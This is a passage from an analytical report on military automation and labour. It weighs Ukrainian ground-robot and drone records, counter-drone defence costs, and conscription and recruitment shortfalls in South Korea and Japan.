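| Nobody flies or operates sensors | 82 |

Even complete autonomy in the air would remove only 26 of the 108 people, or 24 percent. A government that wanted a much smaller squadron would have to reduce maintenance, which Harrison considers a more promising near-term use of AI. Software might predict which parts will soon fail, and robots might do some of the servicing if engineers designed the aircraft for it. The intelligence staff, who are not in this table, may be easier to replace. Watling writes that automation has already cut the number of analysts behind each Reaper, though the number remains well above what aerial reconnaissance needed before.

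Watling's squad will become outdated in a similar way. Better software could get the robot past the farm gate and stop it from firing at dead targets. If the robot then needed no supervisor, the squad could also drop the supervisor's companion and shrink from 12 people to 10. The eight in the assault teams would stay until a machine could clear a building. But the supervisor is also the person who can stop the gun, so cutting those two soldiers would mean giving up human oversight on the spot.

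Cheap expendable drones need few of the maintainers who make up more than half of a Reaper patrol, because each drone flies only once and nobody has to overhaul it. The unit instead needs people to carry the drones forward, fit the explosives and fly them, and a factory has to replace each drone by the next day.

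## Records from the war in Ukraine and from drone defence

Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 100,000 missions between 1 January and 20 August 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). The robots are wheeled or tracked vehicles, some weighing about a ton, and a soldier usually steers each one from a distance. The total includes only deliveries of supplies and evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. The ministry represents one side in the war and wants to show that its robots save lives.

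### Deliveries to the front

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies reach Ukrainian positions. Trucks bring them to distribution points in the rear. Soldiers then move the loads to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry them on foot. Each transfer makes the loads smaller and creates patterns that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Some soldiers have had to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

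Robots cover the last part of this route, where the risk to other vehicles is too high. Near the town of Myrnohrad in November 2025, no other vehicle could get through and walking was extremely dangerous, according to the Conflict Intelligence Team (2025), an independent group that tracks the war.

The 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion of ground robots. The brigade reports that about 95 percent of its robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. It also reports that monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tonnes in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a year later, and that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Khartiia, another Ukrainian unit known for its robots, also says it uses them mainly for supply.

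The number of people this saves depends on how the supplies would otherwise have been moved. Three hundred tonnes a month is 10 tonnes a day. If soldiers carried 25 kilograms each and made one trip a day, the brigade would need 400 of them. If it used pickups with a crew of two, each carrying half a tonne, it would need 20 trips a day and at most 40 people.

The lower figure may be more accurate. In *«UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War»* (Koval, 2026), Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the brigade's robot battalion, says that robots have replaced pickups and armoured vehicles in some units. He also says that every combat unit needs a workshop with mechanics, welders, network engineers and radio technicians, and that the battalion doesn't have enough people for its growing number of tasks. The school he runs gave its advanced course to 257 service members in a year. A brigade that replaced 40 drivers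 could easily need 40 operators and mechanics.

Pavlov's stated aim is to move soldiers to safer positions, which displaces labour. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) similarly concludes that because people operate ground robots remotely, the robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs, but an operator survives when the enemy destroys the machine.

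Some Ukrainian officers claim much more. Mykola Zinkevich, who commands a company of strike robots, said that robots had replaced about 6,000 infantry on the most dangerous parts of the front during an offensive in September and October 2026. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал reported his claim in *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* (2026). Even if correct, the figure is for infantry the army kept out of danger, without subtracting the people who operated, repaired and delivered the robots.

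### What the mission count leaves out

The ministry recorded 7,511 robot missions in January 2026 and 14,059 in May. By October the monthly total had reached 31,398, according to 24 Канал's *Украинские военные установили рекорд по применению НРК* (2026). Part of this growth may come from better reporting. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* quotes the defence minister as saying that the number of units reporting robot missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months. If those months were January to May, the average unit reported 64 missions at the start and 61 at the end. In that case, the whole increase came from additional units reporting missions. Some had probably just received robots, while others may already have had them and only begun to report.

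Units also have a reason to report as many missions as they can, because they earn points for each confirmed mission and can exchange them for drones, jammers and more robots. Confirmation makes it harder to invent missions, but a unit could still split one delivery into two.

Counts of robot missions also don't measure lives saved. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said of 22,000 robot missions over three months that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times". That would be true only if every mission would have killed someone had people carried it out. If one in 50 would have, 100,000 robot missions saved about 2,000 lives.

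The ministry doesn't publish how many robots it loses. By late August it had contracted for more than 22,000, or about one for every five recorded missions. Many of them may not have been delivered by then, so the ratio doesn't show how many missions a robot survives, but it fits Bidochko's account that mines, drones, gunfire and difficult ground frequently destroy the robots.

### Six robots for one soldier

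In autumn 2025 the First Separate Medical Battalion used ground robots to try to rescue a severely wounded Ukrainian soldier trapped in a settlement under Russian control. According to the battalion's account in *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025), the first six attempts failed and the battalion lost six robots, four of which belonged to neighbouring units. The seventh robot hit a mine and came under drone attack, but brought the soldier back alive 33 days after the injury. It travelled 64 kilometres, according to Bidochko.

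Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000. At that price, the six lost robots cost $60,000 to $180,000, so the rescue was worthwhile if the army valued the soldier's life at more than that. A commander has to decide before knowing how many attempts will fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a failure costs a robot worth c, and the army values the life at V, another attempt is worthwhile when

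p × V > (1 − p) × c

| Chance of success per attempt | Value of a life above which an attempt is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $10,000 to $30,000 |
| 1 in 7 | $60,000 to $180,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $190,000 to $570,000 |

All of these values are far below the $10 million or more that American regulators put on a life when they assess safety rules. The calculation would be different if the army counted only labour. The soldier had worn a tourniquet for 33 days and was unlikely to return to the front, so the army probably regained no labour for the six robots it used up.

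Price is also a poor measure when an army can't buy more robots. Pavlov said in April 2026 that the state had bought 15,000 robots in 2025 and that none were left in stock. Each of the six robots lost in the rescue might have made 20 more supply runs. If soldiers had to make those 120 runs instead, and one run in 50 killed someone, an average of 2.4 people would have died on the runs, compared with the one saved by the rescue. A commander who is short of robots therefore has to weigh the lives they could save in a rescue against the lives they could save on supply runs, whatever the robots cost.

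If people had been sent instead, and each failed attempt had killed even one of them, six rescuers would have died to save one person. A commander would probably have stopped long before the seventh attempt. In that case the robots made possible a rescue that nobody would otherwise have tried, rather than replacing a human team.

### Where the infantry went

Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukrainian front-line units often have 50 to 60 percent of the people they should have, and some have only 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of the front line. Livingstone writes that Ukraine is in many cases replacing infantry with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery.

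However, the army was short of soldiers before it had many ground robots. In January 2026, when robots made about 240 trips a day along the whole front, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Analysts estimated the shortfall at 300,000 people. Robots can't have caused a shortage that large, and a government that had deliberately replaced its infantry wouldn't be looking for so many more soldiers.

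Aerial drones have a more complicated role, because both sides had large numbers of them earlier. They make it dangerous to gather many soldiers in one place, so even a commander with plenty of infantry would spread them out. They may also make men less willing to serve. Drones could therefore have helped cause the shortage as well as helping Ukraine cope with it.

Thinly held front lines have proved risky when drones can't fly. In November 2025, sparsely held Ukrainian positions helped Russian soldiers infiltrate while bad weather, including fog, disrupted some drone operations, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 15, 2025* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group. ISW adds that the Ukrainians also lacked artillery, which could have kept firing. The infiltration shows that drones had not fully replaced the missing infantry.

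The shortage also changes what counts as the cost of a soldier. Pay hardly matters to a government that can't find enough soldiers at that pay. The relevant cost is whatever it would take to get one more infantryman, including the political consequences of drafting younger men. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that a shortage of soldiers pushes an army towards machines, but weak evidence about whether high wages do.

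Robots may also help an army keep people who would otherwise leave. In dev.ua's *50% of our unit’s fighters are former SZChshnyky* (2025), Zinkevich says that half of the fighters in the strike-robot company had earlier gone absent without leave. If they came back because operating a robot is safer than sitting in a trench, the army had more soldiers because of the robots. But this is only one company, and its fighters may have had other reasons to return.

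### Attacks without infantry

According to Bidochko, Khartiia carried out Ukraine's first fully robotic ground operation in late 2024. 404 Media reports that the robots took the position, but people then went in to secure it. In the summer of 2025, a robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days. Drones overhead watched for Russian soldiers and sent their positions to the robot's remote operator. Small Wars Journal reports that the robot held ground that would otherwise have required infantry. The robot's operator and the drone crews still had to work throughout.

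In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of Black Sea coast that Ukrainian commandos had raided two years earlier. The robot had a remotely operated gun and an AI-assisted targeting system.

The largest test was Operation Vivaldi, the offensive near Lyman in eastern Ukraine in which Zinkevich said robots had replaced 6,000 infantry. According to *Armored assaults aren’t dead* (Axe, 2026), robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but infantry in armoured trucks had to drive in and hold the ground.

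In early November 2026, Ukrainian forces attacked near Lyman with 28 robots and no infantry. Eighteen robots each carried two anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to set off in Russian trenches. Russian sources say Russian forces stopped the attack with first-person-view drones and air-dropped bombs. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones defeated the attack, but points out that Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots and that the next attack might get through.

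Twenty-eight robots at $10,000 to $30,000 each cost $280,000 to $840,000, not counting their weapons. Whatever else the Ukrainians lost, none of their infantrymen died in the attack. A commander can therefore repeat a failed attack, or try attacks that would be reckless with people. Robots might then lead to more assaults and more work for operators, without a matching fall in the need for infantry.

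Fedorov, by then no longer minister, had announced a more ambitious plan that September. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*, reports that Fedorov hoped to send robots built somewhat like people to the front within six months and to mount an attack without infantry within a year. "We want to eventually substitute our infantry with these robots," Fedorov said. He had to use an AI-generated video to show what they would do, because the jobs are still too complicated for the robots Ukraine has. The November attack met the second goal only in that no infantry took part. A force without infantry would also have to do the work of the assault teams in Watling's squad and hold what it captured.

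### How much of the damage drones do

The published figures for aerial drones come from different years and count different things. CSIS's *Fewer Soldiers, More Drones* said in 2025 that Ukraine was on track to make more than 2.5 million drones a year. Mandle's *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (2026), a sceptical article in a US Army War College journal, puts Ukraine's capacity at about 4 million. Most of the other figures below appear in Cody's *The End of the Exposed Warfighter* (2026), which quotes the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, the Polish research centre OSW and a leaked Russian manual. The last row comes from *Scaling to autonomous war drones*, by techletters.

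| Measure | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First-person-view drones that fail | 60–80% | RUSI field interviews, winter 2024–25 |
| Drones' share of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment | 60–70% | RUSI, same interviews |
| Drones' share of targets destroyed at the active front | Nearly 85% | OSW |
| Attack drones' share of Russian losses of people and equipment | Up to 70% | Leaked Russian army manual: party to the war |
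| Vehicles destroyed by first-person-view drones | 10–15% | Reports quoted by Mandle |
| Cost of drones per Russian soldier hit, 2026 | $878–1,000 | Ukrainian commanders: party to the war |

The 60 to 70 percent and 10 to 15 percent figures measure different things. RUSI's figure covers all tactical drones and includes damaged as well as destroyed equipment. Mandle's covers only vehicles destroyed by first-person-view drones. Mandle adds that most of these drones' strikes hit vehicles that a mine or missile had already stopped. If a mine immobilises a tank and a drone then burns it, an analyst can credit the loss to either. If an army stopped laying mines because drones were credited with 70 percent of losses, its drones would soon become less effective.

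The Russian manual is useful because Russia has no obvious interest in exaggerating Ukraine's success. But because the manual is about countering these drones, it may overstate the danger.

The commanders' cost per soldier was about $1,650 in 2024 and has since fallen by around 40 percent or more. The lower figure is plausible only for cheap drones. If 70 percent of drones fail, a hit costs $1,000 with $300 drones and $1,667 with $500 drones. Neither amount includes pay or the scouting drones that find the target.

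Production figures also give a rough idea of how many people the drones need. Four million drones a year is about 11,000 a day. If Ukraine launched them all and each crew of three launched five a day, it would need about 2,200 crews, or 6,600 people, every day. A second shift would double this to 13,200, not counting trainers, repairers and drivers. The total would be a small part of a large army, but most of them would need technical training.

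### The case that drones have decided little

Mandle argues that drones have changed tactics in Ukraine without giving either side a decisive advantage. Ukraine used them first, but Russia soon built its own arsenal and has kept up its "meat-grinder" infantry assaults. Both armies are dangerously short of people despite making huge numbers of drones. Mandle thinks drones won't replace soldiers unless militaries adopt full autonomy, because people still have to steer them or approve their attacks.

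Much of the article's evidence is older than its date of August 2026, and one passage cites analysts who expected peace talks in 2025. Later events partly support Mandle. In *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*, Vivdych (2026) reports from a Ukrainian brigade that Russian infantry was still attacking near Lyman in late November 2026, but in groups of two to four. At least in that sector, the attacks no longer looked like massed assaults.

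Operation Vivaldi is harder to reconcile with the view that drones bring only small local successes. Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack, which ISW took as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage in drones there (Zoria, 2026, *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia’s drones out of the fight*). The Ukrainian corps says it liberated more than 176 square kilometres. That is a real gain but far from enough to decide the war, and infantry still had to occupy the ground.

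Drones could save labour even if, as Mandle argues, they haven't won the war. Two armies with equally good drones could remain deadlocked with half as many soldiers on each side. Testing whether drones save labour would require knowing how many people Ukraine would need to hold the same line without them, and no wartime record can provide that number.

### Cheap attackers and expensive defenders

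Drones in this war can destroy equipment worth far more than they cost. Cody estimates that drones costing less than $3 million in total destroyed about 2,600 Russian tanks, worth more than $11 billion. This assumes one $1,000 drone per tank. Cody accepts that destroying a tank often takes several drones, but argues that the cost ratio would still heavily favour the attacker with ten times as many.

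The larger problem is that the calculation leaves out the drones that hit nothing. Four million drones a year at $500 each cost $2 billion. Most of them have targets other than tanks, so it would be unfair to set the whole $2 billion against the tanks, but the cost of failed drones still has to be counted. A proper ratio would compare the value of everything the drones destroy with the full cost of the drones and their crews.

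Costs are easier to compare at sea, because there are few attacks and the targets are large. By Cody's figures, five uncrewed boats costing about $250,000 each sank the *Sergey Kotov*, a Russian patrol ship worth about $65 million, or about 50 times their combined cost. The boats replaced very few Ukrainian sailors, since Ukraine had almost no surface fleet. They let it attack ships, which it had largely been unable to do.

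Air defence has the opposite problem, because the defender's weapon can cost far more than the attacker's. In this hypothetical case, an attacker sends 100 drones that cost $30,000 each, or $3 million in total. Each drone that gets through does $2 million of damage to a power station. The defender has missiles that cost $1 million each and hit 90 percent of the time, and interceptor drones that cost $5,000 each and hit 60 percent of the time. If an interceptor drone misses, the defender has time to send one more.

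| Defence | Spent on interceptors | Damage | Total | Defender's cost per $1 of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $200 million | $67 |
| Missiles only | $100 million | $20 million | $120 million | $40 |
| Interceptor drones only | $0.7 million | $32 million | $32.7 million | $11 |
| Interceptor drones, then missiles | $16.7 million | $3.2 million | $19.9 million | $7 |

Firing a $1 million missile at a $30,000 drone is worthwhile here if the defender has nothing cheaper, because it prevents an average of $1.8 million in damage. But the defender can't keep doing so for long, since it spends about $33 on missiles for every dollar the attacker spends. It may also run out of missiles. If it has only 50 missiles for 100 drones and the other 50 drones get through unopposed, the raid costs it $160 million. If interceptor drones engage the raid first, the defender needs an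 average of 16 missiles.

Ukraine has moved in this direction. Its Sting interceptor drones had brought down more than 1,500 Shahed attack drones by November 2025, according to *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (Kasapoglu, 2025). Mandle describes how Ukraine also built a cheap detection network from mobile phones and microphones on poles, which pick up the sound of approaching drones so that gunners know where to aim. The same cost comparison applies to the 2026 Iran war, because Iran designed the Shahed. Even a rich country would be in the second row of the table if it had expensive missiles and no interceptor drones. Before that war, the US Navy had to use far costlier munitions against cheap Houthi drones in the Red Sea.

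Defenders who use cheap interceptors need pilots to fly them. In the example, the defender makes 140 interceptor flights. If the raid lasts 20 minutes and each flight takes ten minutes, one pilot can make two flights, so the power station needs 70 pilots on duty. If software steered the interceptors and one person could oversee ten at a time, seven people would be enough.

Seventy pilots would cost $7.7 million a year, based on the Congressional Budget Office's figure for a median enlisted member. That is less than the damage from four attack drones, so the defender could afford them. But it would struggle to find and train 70 pilots for every shift at every power station in the country, and most of them would have nothing to do on most nights. Automation is attractive here mainly because large raids are brief and unpredictable and the software costs almost nothing to copy.

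### What it costs to protect a base

CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published in July 2026, estimates the cost of defending an American military installation five miles across. A full set of defences would cost $74 million to buy and install. It would consist of four radars, twelve systems that detect and jam radio signals, four sets of interceptors, sixteen handheld jammers, and a command system to connect them. Support and repair would cost another $5 million a year. The equipment would last only four or five years, partly because the threat changes quickly.

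The defences would cost the same even if no drone ever came, so an adversary with a few thousand dollars' worth of drones can impose a cost of tens of millions by making an attack seem possible. Defending 100 bases would cost $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year. CBO warns that a large enough attack could overwhelm even the full set of defences. It doesn't compare the cost of a drone with the cost of stopping it, so its figures don't include an exchange ratio.

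Jammers do little against drones that fly themselves or receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, and both kinds are already used in Ukraine. As more attackers switch to them, defenders have to rely more on interceptors, which they use up and have to replace.

The estimate leaves out the people who would run the defences, because CBO expects the services to use troops they already have. If the army added people, each base would need a company of 66 soldiers working in three shifts, which would cost $6.6 million a year, more than supporting and repairing the equipment. If the $74 million is spread over four or five years, the yearly total is $26 million to $30 million, and the soldiers account for about a quarter of it.

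Software that allowed half as many soldiers to run the system would save $3.3 million a year at each base. Across 100 bases, it would save $330 million a year and require 3,300 fewer soldiers. Higher personnel costs would clearly strengthen the argument for automation here, because the machines stay in one place, do a repetitive job and need somebody on watch at all hours. But if the services take the soldiers from existing units, the saving won't appear in the budget for drone defence, and the officials who choose the equipment may see no reason to pay for the software.

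## Comparisons between countries: scarce recruits, wages and casualties

South Korea and Japan are both short of young people to recruit, and both have plans for tens of thousands of drones. These cases appear to support the claim that costly soldiers lead to automation, but South Korea's plan for 2040 would keep almost nine-tenths of its present defence workforce. Research covering many countries mostly attributes the spread of drones to threats, technical ability and the arrival of a willing seller.

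### What a conscript costs

A conscript costs the country whatever that person would have produced in a civilian job, and the pay in the defence budget covers only part of that. Suppose 1,000 conscripts guard a border. Their pay totals $10 million a year, but they could earn $30 million as civilians. A sensor system that could do the same job costs $20 million a year.

| Yearly cost, $ million | To the ministry | To the country |
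|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conscripts | 10 | 30 |
| Sensor system | 20 | 20 |

The ministry keeps the conscripts, although the sensors would leave the country $10 million better off. If the government abolished conscription and had to pay guards $30,000 each, the ministry would buy the same sensors for the same work. A researcher who compares countries by their military pay will therefore underestimate how much a country with conscription could gain from automation, but may correctly predict that its ministry won't automate.

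South Korea has moved part of this hidden cost into its budget. A conscript sergeant's monthly pay rose from about 216,000 won in 2017 to 1.5 million won in 2025, when a full-time worker on the minimum wage earned about 2.1 million. This made such a conscript about seven times as expensive for the ministry, but the cost to the country rose far less because the civilian wages that conscripts gave up did not increase nearly as fast.

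### High wages and missing recruits

An army of volunteers can run short of people because it pays too little, or because there are too few people who would serve at any pay the government could afford. The difference depends on how strongly recruitment responds to pay. Let w be the cost of one service member and ε the percentage increase in the number willing to serve when pay rises by 1 percent. To attract one more person, the army has to raise pay for everyone, including those who would have served anyway. The cost of the extra person is therefore

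w × (1 + 1/ε)

If ε is 1, an additional soldier costs twice as much as an average one. If ε is 0.25, an additional soldier costs five times as much, so a machine that costs more than an average soldier may still cost less than an additional one.

Japan's Self-Defense Forces have 247,154 authorised posts but only about 218,000 people, according to *日本自卫队面临兵源短缺，拟扩大无人机和AI应用、招揽女兵* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays Japanese reports. Filling every post would take 13 percent more people. The table shows what that would cost for two assumed values of ε, if civilian pay stayed the same.

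| ε | Pay rise needed | Increase in total payroll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 87% |

A government might accept a 29 percent larger payroll. At 87 percent, it would probably leave posts empty, buy machines or consider conscription.

Pay seems to affect who joins in Japan. In June 2026 the opposition lawmaker Chikage Koga told a parliamentary committee that children from poor families were the most likely to enlist, according to the newspaper Emarat Al Youm. That would fit a force that attracts people with few good alternatives, but it doesn't show how many more would join for a given raise.

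Sweden dealt with a shortage of soldiers by compelling people to serve. It ended peacetime conscription in 2010, failed to fill its units with volunteers, and decided in 2017 to call up about 4,000 young men and women a year. About 100,000 people turned 18 each year, so Sweden needed only about one in 25 of them, but too few would volunteer on the terms it offered. Conscription supplied the soldiers without a large pay rise or machines to take their place. Sweden also had a strategic reason to expand its forces, since Russia had seized Crimea in 2014.

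### South Korea's missing conscripts

South Korea already conscripts men, so it can't solve its shortage the way Sweden did. The number of 20-year-old men fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022. Official forecasts put it at 228,000 in 2035 and about 120,000 in 2043, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*. Some of these men will fail the medical examination, do alternative service or become officers.

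South Korea has about 450,000 troops, 20 percent fewer than six years earlier, according to *South Korean Drone Warriors Take Flight* from CEPA, a Washington think tank. Conscripts make up 60 percent of the active force, or about 270,000 people. They serve for 18 months, so South Korea needs about 180,000 new conscripts a year to maintain that number (270,000 divided by 1.5). That is roughly 70 percent of the number of men who were 20 in 2022.

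President Lee Jae Myung has proposed cutting service for the rank and file from 18 to 10 months and expanding a corps of technically trained non-commissioned officers (NCOs), who would serve 36 months (Yi 2026, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*). The table shows the proposal's estimated effect if the army keeps taking 70 percent of each cohort.

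| Men aged 20 | Conscripts at 18 months' service | Conscripts at 10 months' service | Share who must choose 36 months to keep today's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 257,000 (2022) | 270,000 | 150,000 | 31% |
| 228,000 (2035) | 239,000 | 133,000 | 40% |
| 120,000 (2043) | 126,000 | 70,000 | Impossible |

The last column shows how far pay might solve the problem. In 2035, the army could maintain its current size if four in ten recruits agreed to serve 36 months, which an attractive salary might achieve. By 2043, the average recruit would have to serve almost 39 months, so the army would be too small even if every young man it drafted chose 36. It could still attract women or keep NCOs for ten years instead of three.

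The proposal also suggests that the number of troops is not the government's only concern, since a president who wanted as many soldiers as possible would keep service at 18 months. Based on the 2022 cohort, cutting it to 10 months would remove 120,000 conscripts unless enough men chose the longer term. The decline in births would remove 144,000 by 2043.

### What South Korea wants machines to do

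송 reports that the defence ministry aims to have a force of 63 percent officers and NCOs and 37 percent conscripts by 2040. Officers and NCOs now make up 40 percent of the force, or about 180,000 people. Unless the active force shrinks below about 286,000, the ministry will need more of them than it has now. They cost more than conscripts, so the ministry's average personnel cost will rise partly because it chose a more professional army.

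The ministry plans to cut its total personnel, including civilian staff and standing reservists, by 11 percent, from about 560,000 to 500,000. The number of 20-year-old men will fall much more steeply. The ministry therefore intends to replace most of the missing conscripts with other people, and machines would have to replace far fewer people than the population forecasts suggest.

South Korea's plan for its border with North Korea comes closest to replacing soldiers directly with machines. About 22,000 soldiers guard the forward posts, and the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, wants to reduce them to about 6,000 by around 2040. Soldiers now watch the fence continuously. Under the plan, software would detect suspicious movement and mobile troops would respond. This work suits machines, as does defending a base against drones. But the target of 6,000 covers only border guards, and a full count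 of the staff needed would include the people who repair the sensors and check alarms. The ministry has made each reduction conditional on a review of whether the system works.

Drones are less obviously labour-saving. The ministry wants to train 500,000 "drone warriors" by giving every service member basic drone training (Bahk, 2026, *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*). Ahn has compared the drone to a second personal weapon. A drone that each soldier flies doesn't replace the soldier any more than a rifle does. CEPA expects a shortage of capable operators and instructors to limit the programme, even if the ministry can buy enough aircraft.

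The number of aircraft is also uncertain. On 26 June 2026, AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) reported a plan to produce 110,000 by 2029. The same day, the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported that Ahn had lowered this target to about 60,000. The ministry also wants to increase its drone force about thirtyfold by 2040, but it hasn't published the force's current or target size, so outsiders can't check its progress.

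South Korea's army has lost a fifth of its troops well before most of the machines meant to compensate for them will arrive. The country received four Global Hawks in 2019 and 2020, and the ministry planned to distribute 11,265 commercial drones for training in 2026. It intends to start fielding close-range scouts and small attack drones in larger numbers in 2028.

### Japan's empty posts

Japan plans to cut about 10,000 posts from its army over ten years, mainly to bring the number of posts closer to the number of people. The Self-Defense Forces have about 29,000 vacancies, and the cut would lower their vacancy rate from 12 to 8 percent without any new recruits or drones. The cut alone therefore doesn't show that machines are replacing soldiers.

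The shortage will probably get worse. An internal forecast puts the forces at 180,000 people in 2035, and about 5,000 leave in mid-career each year. Even if 10,000 posts were cut, almost a quarter of the rest would be empty. 凤凰网 reports that a senior defence official admitted understaffed units keep going only because their members overwork. Cutting crews had a similar effect on American ships.

Japan is also trying to recruit more people. It raised starting pay for high-school graduates by about 10,000 yen a month (about 4 percent), to 250,000 yen. If ε were 1 and civilian pay did not change, a 4 percent rise for everyone in the armed forces would eventually bring in around 9,000 people, less than a third of the shortfall, but it might bring in nobody if civilian employers raised wages by as much.

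Women are a larger untapped source of recruits. They made up 8.7 percent of the forces when *The Demographic Deficit*, from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, compared Japan with South Korea, and they are now 17.3 percent of new recruits. Each woman who joins fills a post that would be expected to stay empty based on population forecasts for men.

Japan's government is considering a plan for about 52,000 uncrewed systems over five years from fiscal 2027, according to *Japan's reported target of 52,000 unmanned systems raises questions* (2026). The plan was not final when the article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that opposes Japan's military build-up. Japan would use the systems for long-range strikes and gathering intelligence. They wouldn't directly fill vacancies for cooks or mechanics, although the forces could move people into those jobs from combat roles.

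Many ideas for saving labour in Japan's armed forces involve organisation. The government may merge two of the army's regional commands within five years and move headquarters staff into combat units. For the air force, Brookings' *The personnel base of the Japan Self-Defense Forces* recommends uncrewed aircraft and better technology for defending bases. It also recommends simpler command structures, a different number of training aircraft and personnel who can each do several jobs, as sailors on the Littoral Combat Ship already do.

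### Similar plans, several motives

According to these reports, South Korea and Japan are planning similar numbers of drones relative to the size of their forces, even though South Korea conscripts its soldiers and Japan relies on volunteers.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | About 450,000 | About 218,000 |
| Recruitment | Conscripts and career soldiers | Volunteers |
| Main changes for personnel | More officers, NCOs, reservists and civilians | Fewer posts, higher pay, more women |
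| Planned drones | 60,000 or 110,000 by 2029 | About 52,000 over five years |
| Planned drones per 1,000 troops | 133 or 244 | 239 |

The totals probably include very different machines. Japan's are meant to strike and gather intelligence at long range, while many of South Korea's are cheap aircraft for training or use near the front. Until 2026 Japan, too, had bought large uncrewed aircraft only in small numbers, such as the three Global Hawks it received in 2022 and 2023.

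South Korea and Japan also have reasons to buy drones that are unrelated to their low birth rates. CEPA gives two reasons for South Korea's purchases: its shrinking population, and the threat from North Korea, which has sent soldiers and instructors to learn from the war in Ukraine. *Japan rethinks defense strategy as Ukraine drone war redefines deterrence*, in Japan Today, attributes Japan's change of policy to that war and to the threat from China and North Korea. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* that Japan had already doubled its defence spending to about 2 percent of GDP under a strategy it adopted in 2022. An increase that large can be expected to raise purchases of most kinds of equipment.

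Comparing ageing countries with their rivals doesn't help much either. *The Rising Security Challenge of East Asia's "Dual Graying"* (Oros, 2023) reports that the median age in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan has passed 40, and that China and Russia are close behind. These countries also threaten or feel threatened by one another. Separating the effects of scarce recruits from those of threat requires comparing more countries, including young ones with dangerous neighbours and old ones without them.

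### Tanks per soldier

The broadest evidence on equipment concerns armoured vehicles. In *The Army You Have*, Sechser and Saunders (2010) measured how mechanised each country's army was between 1979 and 2001 by its mix of armoured vehicles and personnel. They examined several possible influences on mechanisation, including a country's recent experience of war.

Their most useful result for the claim about costs concerns counterinsurgency, the fight against armed rebels among a civilian population. Such a war requires many soldiers on foot, and tanks may hinder them. Countries that had recently lost or drawn a counterinsurgency war on their own territory had fewer vehicles per soldier, after accounting for other factors. Countries that had failed in one abroad had slightly more. Saunders and Sechser (2014), in *The new defense budget may change less than you think*, suggest that a government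 can give up foreign interventions but not the fight against rebels at home.

Saunders and Sechser applied this to the American defence budget of 2014, which cut the army during the same debate that prompted Work and Brimley's paper. They accept that money was part of the reason. But the United States had just fought two frustrating counterinsurgencies abroad, and other countries in that position had tended to turn from manpower to weapons. Someone who looked only at rising American pay would attribute the whole change to pay.

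The study covers crewed vehicles, so it provides little direct evidence about drones. The ratio of vehicles to soldiers can also rise because an army dismisses infantry and keeps its old tanks. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that wages are the cause when a force changes its mix of people and equipment.

### Casualties and regime type

Soldiers can also be expensive because a government fears losing them. Suppose it treats each death as a loss of $10 million. This adds $10,000 to the yearly cost of a soldier if one in 1,000 dies each year, and $200,000 if one in 50 does. At the higher rate, pay becomes a minor part of the decision to send a machine instead.

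Elected leaders may care more about casualties, since voters can punish them for losses. In *Democracy and the Preparation for War* (2001), the political scientist Erik Gartzke examined whether regime type affects how states anticipate casualties when they build their forces. If it does, democracies should spend more on equipment and rely less on soldiers than autocracies do. The comparison is difficult because democracies also tend to be rich, with higher wages and more capital and engineers. A democracy with a well-equipped army may be trying to avoid casualties, high wages or both, so it has to be compared with an autocracy of similar wealth.

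In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data set on which countries acquired uncrewed aircraft. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes. Democracies' fear of casualties can't explain why autocracies did so, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that each type of regime has its own incentives.

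They also found that a country's technological capacity strongly predicts whether it will get the most sophisticated drones. Countries with capable engineers usually pay soldiers well too, so even if rich countries have better drones, soldiers' wages may not be the reason.

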